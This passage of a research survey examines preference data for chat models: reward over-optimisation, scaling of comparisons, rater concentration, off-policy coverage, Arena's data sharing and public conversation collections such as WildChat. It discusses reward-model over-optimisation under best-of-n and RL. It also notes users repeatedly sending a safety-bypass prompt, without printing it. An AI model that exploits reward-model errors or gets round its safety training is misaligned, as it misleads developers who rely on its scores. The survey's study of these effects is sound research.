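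The experiments also measured over-optimisation, which happens when developers push a chat model too hard towards high scores. One way to apply this pressure is best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. As $n$ grows, the score from the small reward model keeps rising, while the true score rises at first and then falls.

Gao and colleagues fitted the true score with the formula

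$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have drifted from the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, so the penalty in RLHF already limits it. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the best drift would be 2.5, and at a drift of 5 the whole gain would be gone. Reward models with more data reached higher true scores and over-optimised less.

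Part of the explanation is that a reward model's score is the true quality plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. If the errors vary as much as the true quality, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such random error would only slow the improvement, but the true score fell, so the reward models must also have made errors that got worse as the answers moved away from those in the training data.

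A stronger drift penalty doesn't make up for missing ratings. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the true score the model reached at a given drift, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings. Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the results.

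### Why each further judgment adds less

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the average gain in true score can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of judged answers that are relevant to a new prompt.

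The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and in the simplified model a developer can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. A hundred times as many answers increases the best answer's margin above average by only a little more than half.

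To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the best true score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. On that curve, about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by the first 10,000, and two-thirds by the first 30,000. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten early. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

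This is fairly good news for a team that can collect a few tens of thousands of judgments, but there are reasons not to take the numbers literally. The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, so its smallest set covered two prompts and its largest covered 1,000. Because larger sets always included more prompts, the curve can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. User ratings usually come from a different prompt each time, so 10,000 of them would cover far more prompts than 10,000 comparisons did here. On the other hand, a model acting as judge is more consistent than a crowd of people, and Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the formula with human judgments or by training a chat model.

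The formula also suggests that the permitted drift $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$, since faster growth risks over-optimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ can rise by about 2.3, which in best-of-$n$ sampling means choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. A team with few ratings should therefore choose from fewer answers, or stop training earlier, than in a published recipe based on a large set of ratings.

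### Whether careful selection can replace volume

Some developers argue that the quality of ratings matters more than their number. The best evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources. In tests on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data gave no improvement over the starting model, but adding checked pairs kept improving results. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that early version, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion.

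How people checked the pairs also mattered. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. Checking by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points, which is too little to be sure of because the sets of pairs in this comparison could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had search engines, other tools and written guidance for each pair, none of which is available to a user who clicks a thumb.

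Extra prompts can even reduce a model's performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that overall performance clearly fell when developers raised the share of newly collected prompts in training from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts.

But selection still requires a large collection to select from, and Liu and colleagues at Skywork saw their biggest gains at the stage that added the largest number of checked pairs. The university's page would take nearly eight years to collect their 290,000 pairs. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that reward models improve with both more data and more varied data, but that putting more resources into RLHF as a whole soon brings smaller gains.

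In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as the judgments. As the data grew, all the models got better at spotting answers with planted flaws, and the largest also got steadily better at recognising correct answers. More data brought no improvement on tests of what people or GPT-4 prefer. With more training, the models relied less on length and formatting, which some of those tests reward, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains the lack of improvement.

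They then continued training on three smaller sets of ratings, with and without the forum votes as a first step. The table gives the percentage of human choices on Chatbot Arena that each reward model predicted correctly, after an adjustment for length and formatting, where guessing would give 50%.

| Final set of ratings | 7B model | 7B model, forum votes first | 72B model | 72B model, forum votes first |
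|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

The 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which trained annotators rated under strict guidelines, did about as well as 100,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, which language models rated. Careful rating can therefore make up for having much less data. The 800,000 pairs still did about three points better than either, but starting with forum votes let the 7,000-pair models close more than half of that gap at both sizes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three sets differ in subject as well as in size and care. It seems reasonable to conclude that a few thousand careful judgments are worth having, and that a team with so few should start with a reward model already trained on somebody else's data.

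### When a few people do most of the rating

The sample sizes above assume that ratings are independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, a few people often supply most of them. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) studied the system that lets users of the social network X rate notes attached to posts, and found that 20% of the users gave roughly 80% of the ratings. The most active raters also concentrated on particular authors more than chance would explain. Paid annotators can also contribute unevenly. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from 3,603 annotators, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

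Two ratings from one person tell you less than two from different people, because that person's tastes affect both. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of ratings by the design effect,

$$1 + \rho\left(\frac{\sum m_i^2}{n} - 1\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the number of ratings from person $i$, $n$ is the total, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If everyone gives one rating, the design effect is 1 and nothing changes.

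Suppose the university has 1,000 ratings from 100 people and $\rho$ is 0.1. If each person gave ten, the design effect is 1.9, and the ratings are worth about 526 independent ones. If instead 20 people gave 40 each and the other 80 gave two or three, the design effect is about 4.2, and the ratings are worth only about 240. The margin of error on a win rate near one half is then more than 6 points, compared with 3 points if all 1,000 ratings were independent.

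A single very active user can harm precision more. If one person gave 300 of the 1,000 ratings and 700 others gave one each, the set is only as precise as about 100 independent ratings, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Leaving that person out would cut the margin to under 4 points. A small service should therefore record which ratings came from the same user and limit how much any one user's ratings count.

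Large services have the same problem, though it usually affects them less. The 9.7% gain in hearts at Meta stops being significant at the 5% level once the design effect reaches about 1.17. If each user wrote ten prompts, a correlation of just 0.02 would be enough to reach that level. The 28% gain would remain significant up to a design effect of almost 9.

The design effect corrects only for the extra uncertainty, not for the ways frequent users may want different things from everyone else. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) notes that conversation logs over-represent people with the means and motivation to use a chat model early and often, and contain nothing about people who might use one but don't. It suggests giving more weight to infrequent users and involving non-users directly. Extra weight would help the university little if its infrequent users left only a handful of ratings, because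 the result would then depend heavily on those few ratings.

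## Why ratings of other models' answers transfer only in part

The university could avoid waiting 27 years by downloading public collections, which already hold hundreds of thousands of ratings. But those ratings are for answers that other models wrote, and the university's model may write quite different answers.

Suppose 20% of the university model's answers cite a source that doesn't exist, compared with 1% of a popular model's answers. If the university downloads 5,000 ratings of the popular model's answers, about 50 will be for answers that cite an invented source. With 5,000 ratings of its own model's answers, it would have about 1,000. If people reject roughly half of such answers, the margin of error on the estimated rejection rate is 14 percentage points with 50 ratings and 3 with 1,000. The university could count each of the 50 ratings twenty times to give them more weight, but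 it would still know what people thought of only 50 such answers. To get 1,000, it would need 100,000 ratings of the popular model's answers.

The density ratio measures this mismatch for a single answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that wrote the judged answers and $\pi$ is the model in training. The ratio is 20 for answers with invented sources as a group. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio over all prompts and answers. It is at least 20 in this example, because some answer in the group must have a ratio of 20 or more. $C$ is infinite if $\pi$ can write an answer that $\mu$ never writes.

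When $C$ is large, a reward model can look accurate on the borrowed ratings and still score the new model's answers poorly. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except those with invented sources, which it scores one point too high. Its mean squared error is 0.01 on the popular model's answers, where 1% of the scores are wrong, and 0.2 on the university model's answers, where 20% are wrong. In general, the mean squared error on the new answers can be up to $C$ times the error on the judged answers. Testing the reward model on more of the popular model's answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

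### Coverage in offline and online training

Offline methods, such as DPO, train only on a fixed set of judged answers. Online methods, such as RLHF with PPO, also train on new answers that a reward model scores, so they don't require live users or new ratings.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the two approaches need different coverage. They assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the judged answers, and that the learned scores have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on those answers. They measure success by $J$, the average true score minus the drift penalty. The trained model $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the best possible model $\pi^*$ by

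$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = O(C\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

which means at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The coefficient isn't under the square root because the proof compares two answers, one from each model, and each can be up to $C$ times as likely as in the judged data.

For DPO, $C$ has to cover every model that training could produce, a condition called global coverage. For online RLHF, $C$ only has to cover models within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. This local $C$ is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller. Song and colleagues show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

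The tenant example can illustrate the proof. Suppose the starting model writes only answer A, which lists the papers to collect, or answer B, which recommends a lawyer. It never writes answer C, which invents a law. After perfect training, the probabilities of A and B would still add up to 1. DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an answer's score, leaving aside a term that depends only on the prompt. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the scores of A and B both end up 0.01 too low, each answer's probability is multiplied by $\exp(-0.01/0.1)$, or about 0.905. The missing 9.5% can go to C. This doesn't change DPO's training loss, because the gap between the scores of A and B stays the same and no judgment includes C.

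An online method would prevent this mistake. Once the model starts to write C, the drift penalty becomes infinite, because the starting model gave C a probability of zero. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, so no reward can offset that penalty. The trained model's average score minus its penalty must be at least as high as the starting model's, and its average score can be at most $2R$ higher, so its KL divergence from the starting model can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

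This result shows what can go wrong, but DPO often works well in practice. Real language models give every possible text a nonzero probability, so $C$ is finite, though it may be enormous. Even the local coefficient can grow exponentially with the permitted drift, and Song and colleagues don't know whether online methods need it to be small.

Borrowed ratings raise a further difficulty, because the starting model didn't write the judged answers. The density ratio then splits into two parts:

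$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

The drift penalty limits how far $\pi$ moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but it doesn't reduce the existing difference between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu$. If the university's model invents sources 20 times as often as the popular one before training starts, keeping it close to its starting point preserves that difference. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues did before running DPO, should reduce the difference.

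Song and colleagues also tested a compromise called HyPO. It learns from fixed pairs, as DPO does, but measures drift on fresh, unrated answers from the current model. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% with GPT-4 as the judge, against 44.4% for DPO. It also drifted less, with a KL divergence of 49 instead of 69. HyPO still did worse than PPO, but a team that can't collect more ratings could use it to improve on DPO.

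### Why anything transfers at all

The coverage coefficient is too pessimistic because it treats every answer as separate. A reward model that learns to give rambling a low score in one model's answers can do the same for another's. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numerical features, and 10,000 preference pairs covering only 50 of the answers. The best answer was not among those 50, but DPO and online reinforcement learning both made it more likely because they had learned which features mattered.

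The researchers then ran DPO on 500 answers with no features in common, half of which appeared in the judged pairs. DPO made the unjudged answers more likely on average, although the training data contained no information about their quality. Real ratings presumably fall between these extremes. A preference for clear structure probably carries over between models, but a judgment of one wrong date is of little use for judging a different wrong date.

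### When a model's own answers help most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied how recent a model's answers were when it trained on them. The model wrote between 64 and 256 answers at a time and learned from them in groups of 64. When it wrote only 64, every update used answers from the current version of the model, but when it wrote more, some answers came from a slightly older version.

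The effect depended on how often the starting model already wrote good answers. In one task, the best answers were extremely short, which the starting model rarely produced, and fresher answers led to better results. In another, the best answers were of average length, which the starting model often produced, and freshness hardly mattered. Fresher answers also helped when the researchers cut short most of the judged answers in the first task, so that these no longer resembled what the starting model wrote. Fresher answers again did better in a test with simulated human preferences and a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

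These experiments compare a model's current answers with its own slightly older ones, so they don't show how well another company's answers would work. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They took prompts and answers from the UltraFeedback collection and had an automatic judge, PairRM, choose the better answers. For comparison, they had each model write its own answers, which PairRM also judged. They then trained each model with DPO for one or two rounds.

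The table shows each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatically judged test.

| Model | Before training | Borrowed answers | Own answers | Borrowed answers for two rounds | Borrowed answers, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

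Llama gained about three times as much from its own answers as from borrowed ones, and two rounds of its own answers took it to 44.5%. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from borrowed answers as from its own. After that round, its own answers added 12.5 points, while further borrowed ones added only 3. Phi-2 barely improved with either, and its small changes may be noise.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and in a second stage of training needs high-quality answers close to what it can already write. This fits the starting points of the two larger models. Meta had already trained Llama 3 Instruct on feedback, while this version of Zephyr had only learned to imitate example answers. If a weak model's answers are all poor, choosing the best of them doesn't teach it much, but better answers from other models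 can.

Tajwar and colleagues found, in apparent contrast, that fresh answers were most useful when good ones were rare. Their model kept writing new answers as it improved, so it could reach very short answers in small steps, whereas Sun and colleagues' models wrote only one batch per round. Sun and colleagues also relied on automatic judges throughout, so it is uncertain exactly when to switch from borrowed answers to a model's own. Their results still support training a new model on borrowed judgments first and saving any scarce human judgments for its own later answers.

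Having people judge the model's new answers after every update would be expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper method in which developers generate one batch of the model's own answers before training and mix the judged pairs with existing datasets.

### Moving a reward model to another model

A team can also download a finished reward model instead of the ratings used to train it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with an early version of Tülu 3 8B that had learned from example answers but not from preferences. They trained it with PPO using 17 different reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1.

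They also used reward models for best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the chat model unchanged. The next table compares reward models trained with the same settings on two collections, Tülu and Skywork. PPO used prompts from the Tülu collection. Ranges come from repeated runs. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

| Starting point of the reward model | Judgments | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
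|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu only | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu only | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at picking answers. But PPO with these reward models improved Tülu 3 8B by only about 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.3 points with reward models that started from Tülu and learned from the same judgments. This gap appeared even though Tülu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, and it remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker drift penalty.

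The density ratio may help explain why these reward models worked for choosing between answers but not for training the chat model. An answer can win best-of-16 only if the chat model writes it in one of 16 attempts, so this method can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely. PPO has no such limit, so it can keep moving the chat model towards unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores too highly.

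Reward models also tend to rank the writing of the model they started from slightly higher. Malik and colleagues found this by comparing rankings of eight models' answers to 977 prompts. It isn't clear whether this bias contributed to the poor PPO results, all of which come from training a single chat model.

The mismatch in this experiment was in the reward model's starting point or the prompts in its training data, not in who wrote the judged answers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether developers should judge their own model's answers instead of using popular collections, although Lambert, who worked on RewardBench 2, cites it as evidence that they should. The judgments themselves transferred well, because a reward model that started from Tülu could learn from the same collections and then train Tülu successfully. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a good reward model's recipe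 instead of using the finished model. For a team with few users, this means downloading the ratings and using them to train a copy of its own chat model as a reward model. A downloaded reward model is still useful for best-of-$n$ sampling.

### Where borrowed feedback has worked

Tülu 3 is good evidence that answers borrowed from other models can help. Its developers collected 270,000 pairs of answers from many models and used GPT-4o to judge them. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 54.1 to 60.3, nearly as high as the best PPO run. Some of the answers were Tülu's own, so the gain doesn't show how well borrowed answers would work alone. Zephyr's first round is clearer evidence because it used only borrowed answers.

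Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy judgments "is not well documented". He points to early versions of Claude and Llama 2, whose developers collected new judgments over several rounds of training. This is consistent with a need for fresh judgments, but the repeated rounds also produced more data, so any improvement may have come from having more judgments rather than fresh ones.

An older experiment at Meta often encourages people who want to reuse feedback. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked paid crowdworkers to talk to chatbots that had about 3 billion parameters and could search the internet. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. They could also supply a better search query, point to the relevant search result or write a better reply. The team collected more than 14,000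 conversations.

Meta then used some of this feedback to train BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Workers judged 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a model of the same size given only a few examples in its prompt. The best small model reached 59.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that feedback on small models remains useful for much larger ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed, because BlenderBot 3 also learned from other collections of dialogue. The feedback it used was corrections to particular steps, such as better search queries, rather than simple ratings. A better search query is useful to any model that has to search for the same thing, whereas a thumbs-down only teaches another model to avoid a reply it might never have written. Lambert makes the related point that answers people write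 as examples don't need to resemble the model's own, because training on them doesn't involve comparing a chosen answer with a rejected one.

The university can therefore borrow corrections and example answers more freely than ratings. To find mistakes that are common in its own model but rare in others, it needs people to read its own model's answers, though a small number of answers is enough. If 20% of those answers cite invented sources, compared with 1% of the popular model's, 100 of them should contain about 20 cases, the same number as 2,000 of the popular model's answers.

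## Shared rating sites and public conversation collections

The university could get more people to judge its model by submitting it to a website where visitors already compare models. It could also download people's conversations with other models, which would provide real prompts but few ratings of answers like those its own model gives.

### How a vote on Arena works

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, and two models answer side by side without their names, which stops visitors from rewarding a brand they like. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear immediately after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings. After the vote, the site draws new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so visitors rarely get to know one model well.

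A developer can enter a model before release, when it has no users. Arena shows the model under a codename, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it sooner, and reports the result privately.

The site has far more visitors than most developers could attract. When LMArena, as the company was then called, launched a paid evaluation service, it reported more than 2 million votes a month. If half of those votes concern written answers and are split equally among 200 models, each model takes part in 10,000 votes a month, since each vote involves two models. The university's own page, where 1% of 10,000 daily messages lead to a vote, collects about 3,000 votes a month.

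Even if the university's model takes part in 10,000 votes, the university may not receive them all. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can keep every prompt Arena sends. But visitors vote on Arena's site, so the university depends on Arena to pass the votes on. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, allowed the developer of an unreleased model to get samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena now promises these developers "conversation data" but doesn't specify an amount. If the old limit still applied, a university whose model left Arena after 1,000 votes would get at most 200 judged pairs, about a tenth of what Gao and colleagues' small reward models needed to do much better than guessing.

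Arena also publishes some of its data. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reports that by spring 2025 it had released 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 of its more than 3 million votes. Arena shares some conversations in research datasets but doesn't release its full logs, citing privacy and methodological reasons. A list of votes and model names is enough to recalculate the rankings, but not to train a reward model.

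### Who has received Arena's data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena distributes data from its visitors very unevenly among developers. Its analysis covers 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, which was about 0.9%. The estimate is based on how often each developer's models appeared in comparisons, so it measures the data a developer could have collected. Some developers may have kept or used much less.

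Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began investigating after one of the company's open models seemed to appear less often than commercial rivals.

Singh and colleagues trace the gap to several causes, including how often Arena showed each model. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. This contrast probably overstates the usual difference. The researchers calculated it from about 5,800 comparisons that they recorded between January and March 2025, or about 65 a day if spread evenly, so one day's figure could be far too high by chance. Taking the highest figure also favours developers with many models, because they have more chances of an unusually high day.

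Large developers also enter more models. When Cohere went from one test model to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena had cut traffic to almost nothing for 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. The cuts affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of models with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones, so they explain less of the gap than the other causes do.

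The last cause is where the model runs. Developers that served their own models could collect every prompt, while those whose models ran on another company's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models. A small laboratory that publishes its model's weights and leaves hosting to others therefore gives up most of the prompts.

LMArena disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%. Counting Llama as open doesn't help the university, because Meta is one of the four companies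 with most of the data.

The company also denied favouring large laboratories in tests of unreleased models. It said any developer could enter as many models as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It argued that large laboratories submit more models because they develop more.

The company confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gave visitors a better experience. The site needs visitors, and they have good reason to prefer strong models. But new and small developers seldom have models among the best, so this policy gives the least feedback to developers who have few other sources of it.

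Arena has since changed its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, public models were more likely to appear if they had higher or more uncertain scores (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026, Arena gave models equal chances in most cases, with extra appearances for new or leading models (Arena, 2026). The current policy keeps equal chances for public models in most cases but allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", and it doesn't specify which models benefit. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. It corrects its scores for unequal sampling, which can make the rankings fair but doesn't give a rarely shown model any more feedback.

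During the dispute, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed a simpler remedy in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, arguing that Arena should release all its data so that every developer could train on the same amount. Large companies could still collect more elsewhere, but he expected the extra data to have diminishing value, which fits the flattening curves that Aouad and colleagues found for reward models. Full release would help the university, though most of the votes would still concern other models' answers. Arena would also have to solve the privacy problem first.

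A developer can also pay for feedback. Arena's evaluation service includes samples of the underlying data and offers flexible pricing to non-profit institutions and developers of open models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that customers' annualized use of the service exceeded $30 million by January 2026. Arena has also announced grants of up to $50,000 per project for academic research on evaluation, sometimes with access to its datasets.

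### Whether Arena's data improves a model

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer gains from this data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to imitate example answers, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. The rest was Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

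| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that Arena's data mainly helps a model do well on Arena. LMArena replied that the experiment didn't measure performance on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with a machine judge. That objection is correct, although rankings on ArenaHard correlate closely with Arena's. The correlation doesn't guarantee that training on Arena's prompts would bring the same gain with human voters.

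For a team with few users, the result is more encouraging than either side suggests. MMLU tests knowledge, which training on chat examples is unlikely to add, so the flat score is only weak evidence that the gains were narrow. A better test would use prompts from a different group of real users. If the university's students ask questions similar to those of Arena's visitors, a gain on Arena's prompts is what the university wants. The experiment trained on example answers and did not use votes directly, so it supports the value of Arena's prompts and the accompanying answers but does not show how much each contributed.

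Singh and colleagues describe Arena's visitors as leaning towards software developers, and one released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. Visitors also repeat their own and each other's prompts. When the researchers removed duplicates from 197,000 conversations with Cohere's models, they lost about 20% of the prompts on average. A model trained on last month's prompts will therefore be tested on some of them again this month, which inflates its Arena score. Changes to the site also alter the mix of prompts. Chinese prompts rose to 16.4% of the total in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese ranking, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

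### How the public collections began

A research group can attract users by paying for a model that people already want. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but before they could type, they had to accept an agreement to collect and share their conversations and then confirm a second message. This method is expensive, and the GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023 because of its cost.

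In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released conversations from the early Chatbot Arena and the demonstration page for the Vicuna model. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The team offered 25 models for free over five months, which took several thousand hours on high-end graphics processors. They updated the rankings regularly to keep people interested.

Volunteers wrote and rated the prompts and replies in OpenAssistant. The ratings are therefore off-policy for any model, but the replies can serve as example answers.

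The next table compares these three collections with compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. The user counts for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are estimates based on IP addresses.

| Collection | Size | Users | Human ratings included | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 66,000 conversations | 13,500 | Yes | English, 56% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 210,000 | No | English, 78% |
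| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations | 205,000 | No | English, 53% |
| compar:IA, July 2026 | 641,000 exchanges | Not recorded | About 208,000 | French, about 89% |

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser plugin that lets people donate chats from the services they already use. Donors can rate a single reply or a whole conversation, and delete anything private before it leaves their computer. This avoids the artificial setting of a test site, because donors are using their usual chatbot for their own purposes. But only people who care about open research are likely to install the plugin, and the chats they delete may include the kind of personal question that a model most needs to handle well.

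### Who chats with a free model

Free access to a model attracts particular uses. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat, 62% involved creative writing and 7% involved programming. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions concerned software. *WildVis* (2024) presents a tool for exploring both collections. It shows a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of the near-identical messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from scripts that submitted them in batches.

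Many visitors also try to get a model to misbehave. OpenAI's content filter flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat and 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 0.5% in OpenAssistant. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. A few people can account for much of this behavior, as in WildChat, where 211 users sent one popular prompt for bypassing a model's safety training 3,903 times. Such prompts are useful for safety tests, but a developer that samples the collection without filtering will get a far larger share of them than its own users would send.

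A later version of WildChat extends to July 2025 under the ODC-By licence, which permits reuse with attribution, but newer data isn't always better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the later traffic and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that didn't look like conversation. A team that downloads the full set for its recent prompts should check for the same spikes.

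Despite these biases, the prompts cover a wide range. Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 7B on each of several collections and measured how well it could predict the opening prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in OpenAssistant and in ShareGPT, another public collection, better than any copy except the one trained on the collection itself. This tests prompt coverage directly, but only against other public collections, so it can't show how well WildChat matches the traffic of a private product.

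The answers in a collection lose value faster than the prompts. Zheng and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 7B to imitate different parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The first part had 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The second had 39,000 conversations with open models, and the team used visitors' votes to select these conversations. On MT-Bench, a test where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the first copy scored 6.03 and the second 5.86. On MMLU, they scored 47.7% and 45.0%. The second part had little more than half as much text, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, selecting by votes can only find the best of the available answers, and most of the open models of 2023 wrote poor ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest choosing good prompts from the collection and generating new answers. The university can do this with its own model, but it would still need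 somebody to judge the answers.

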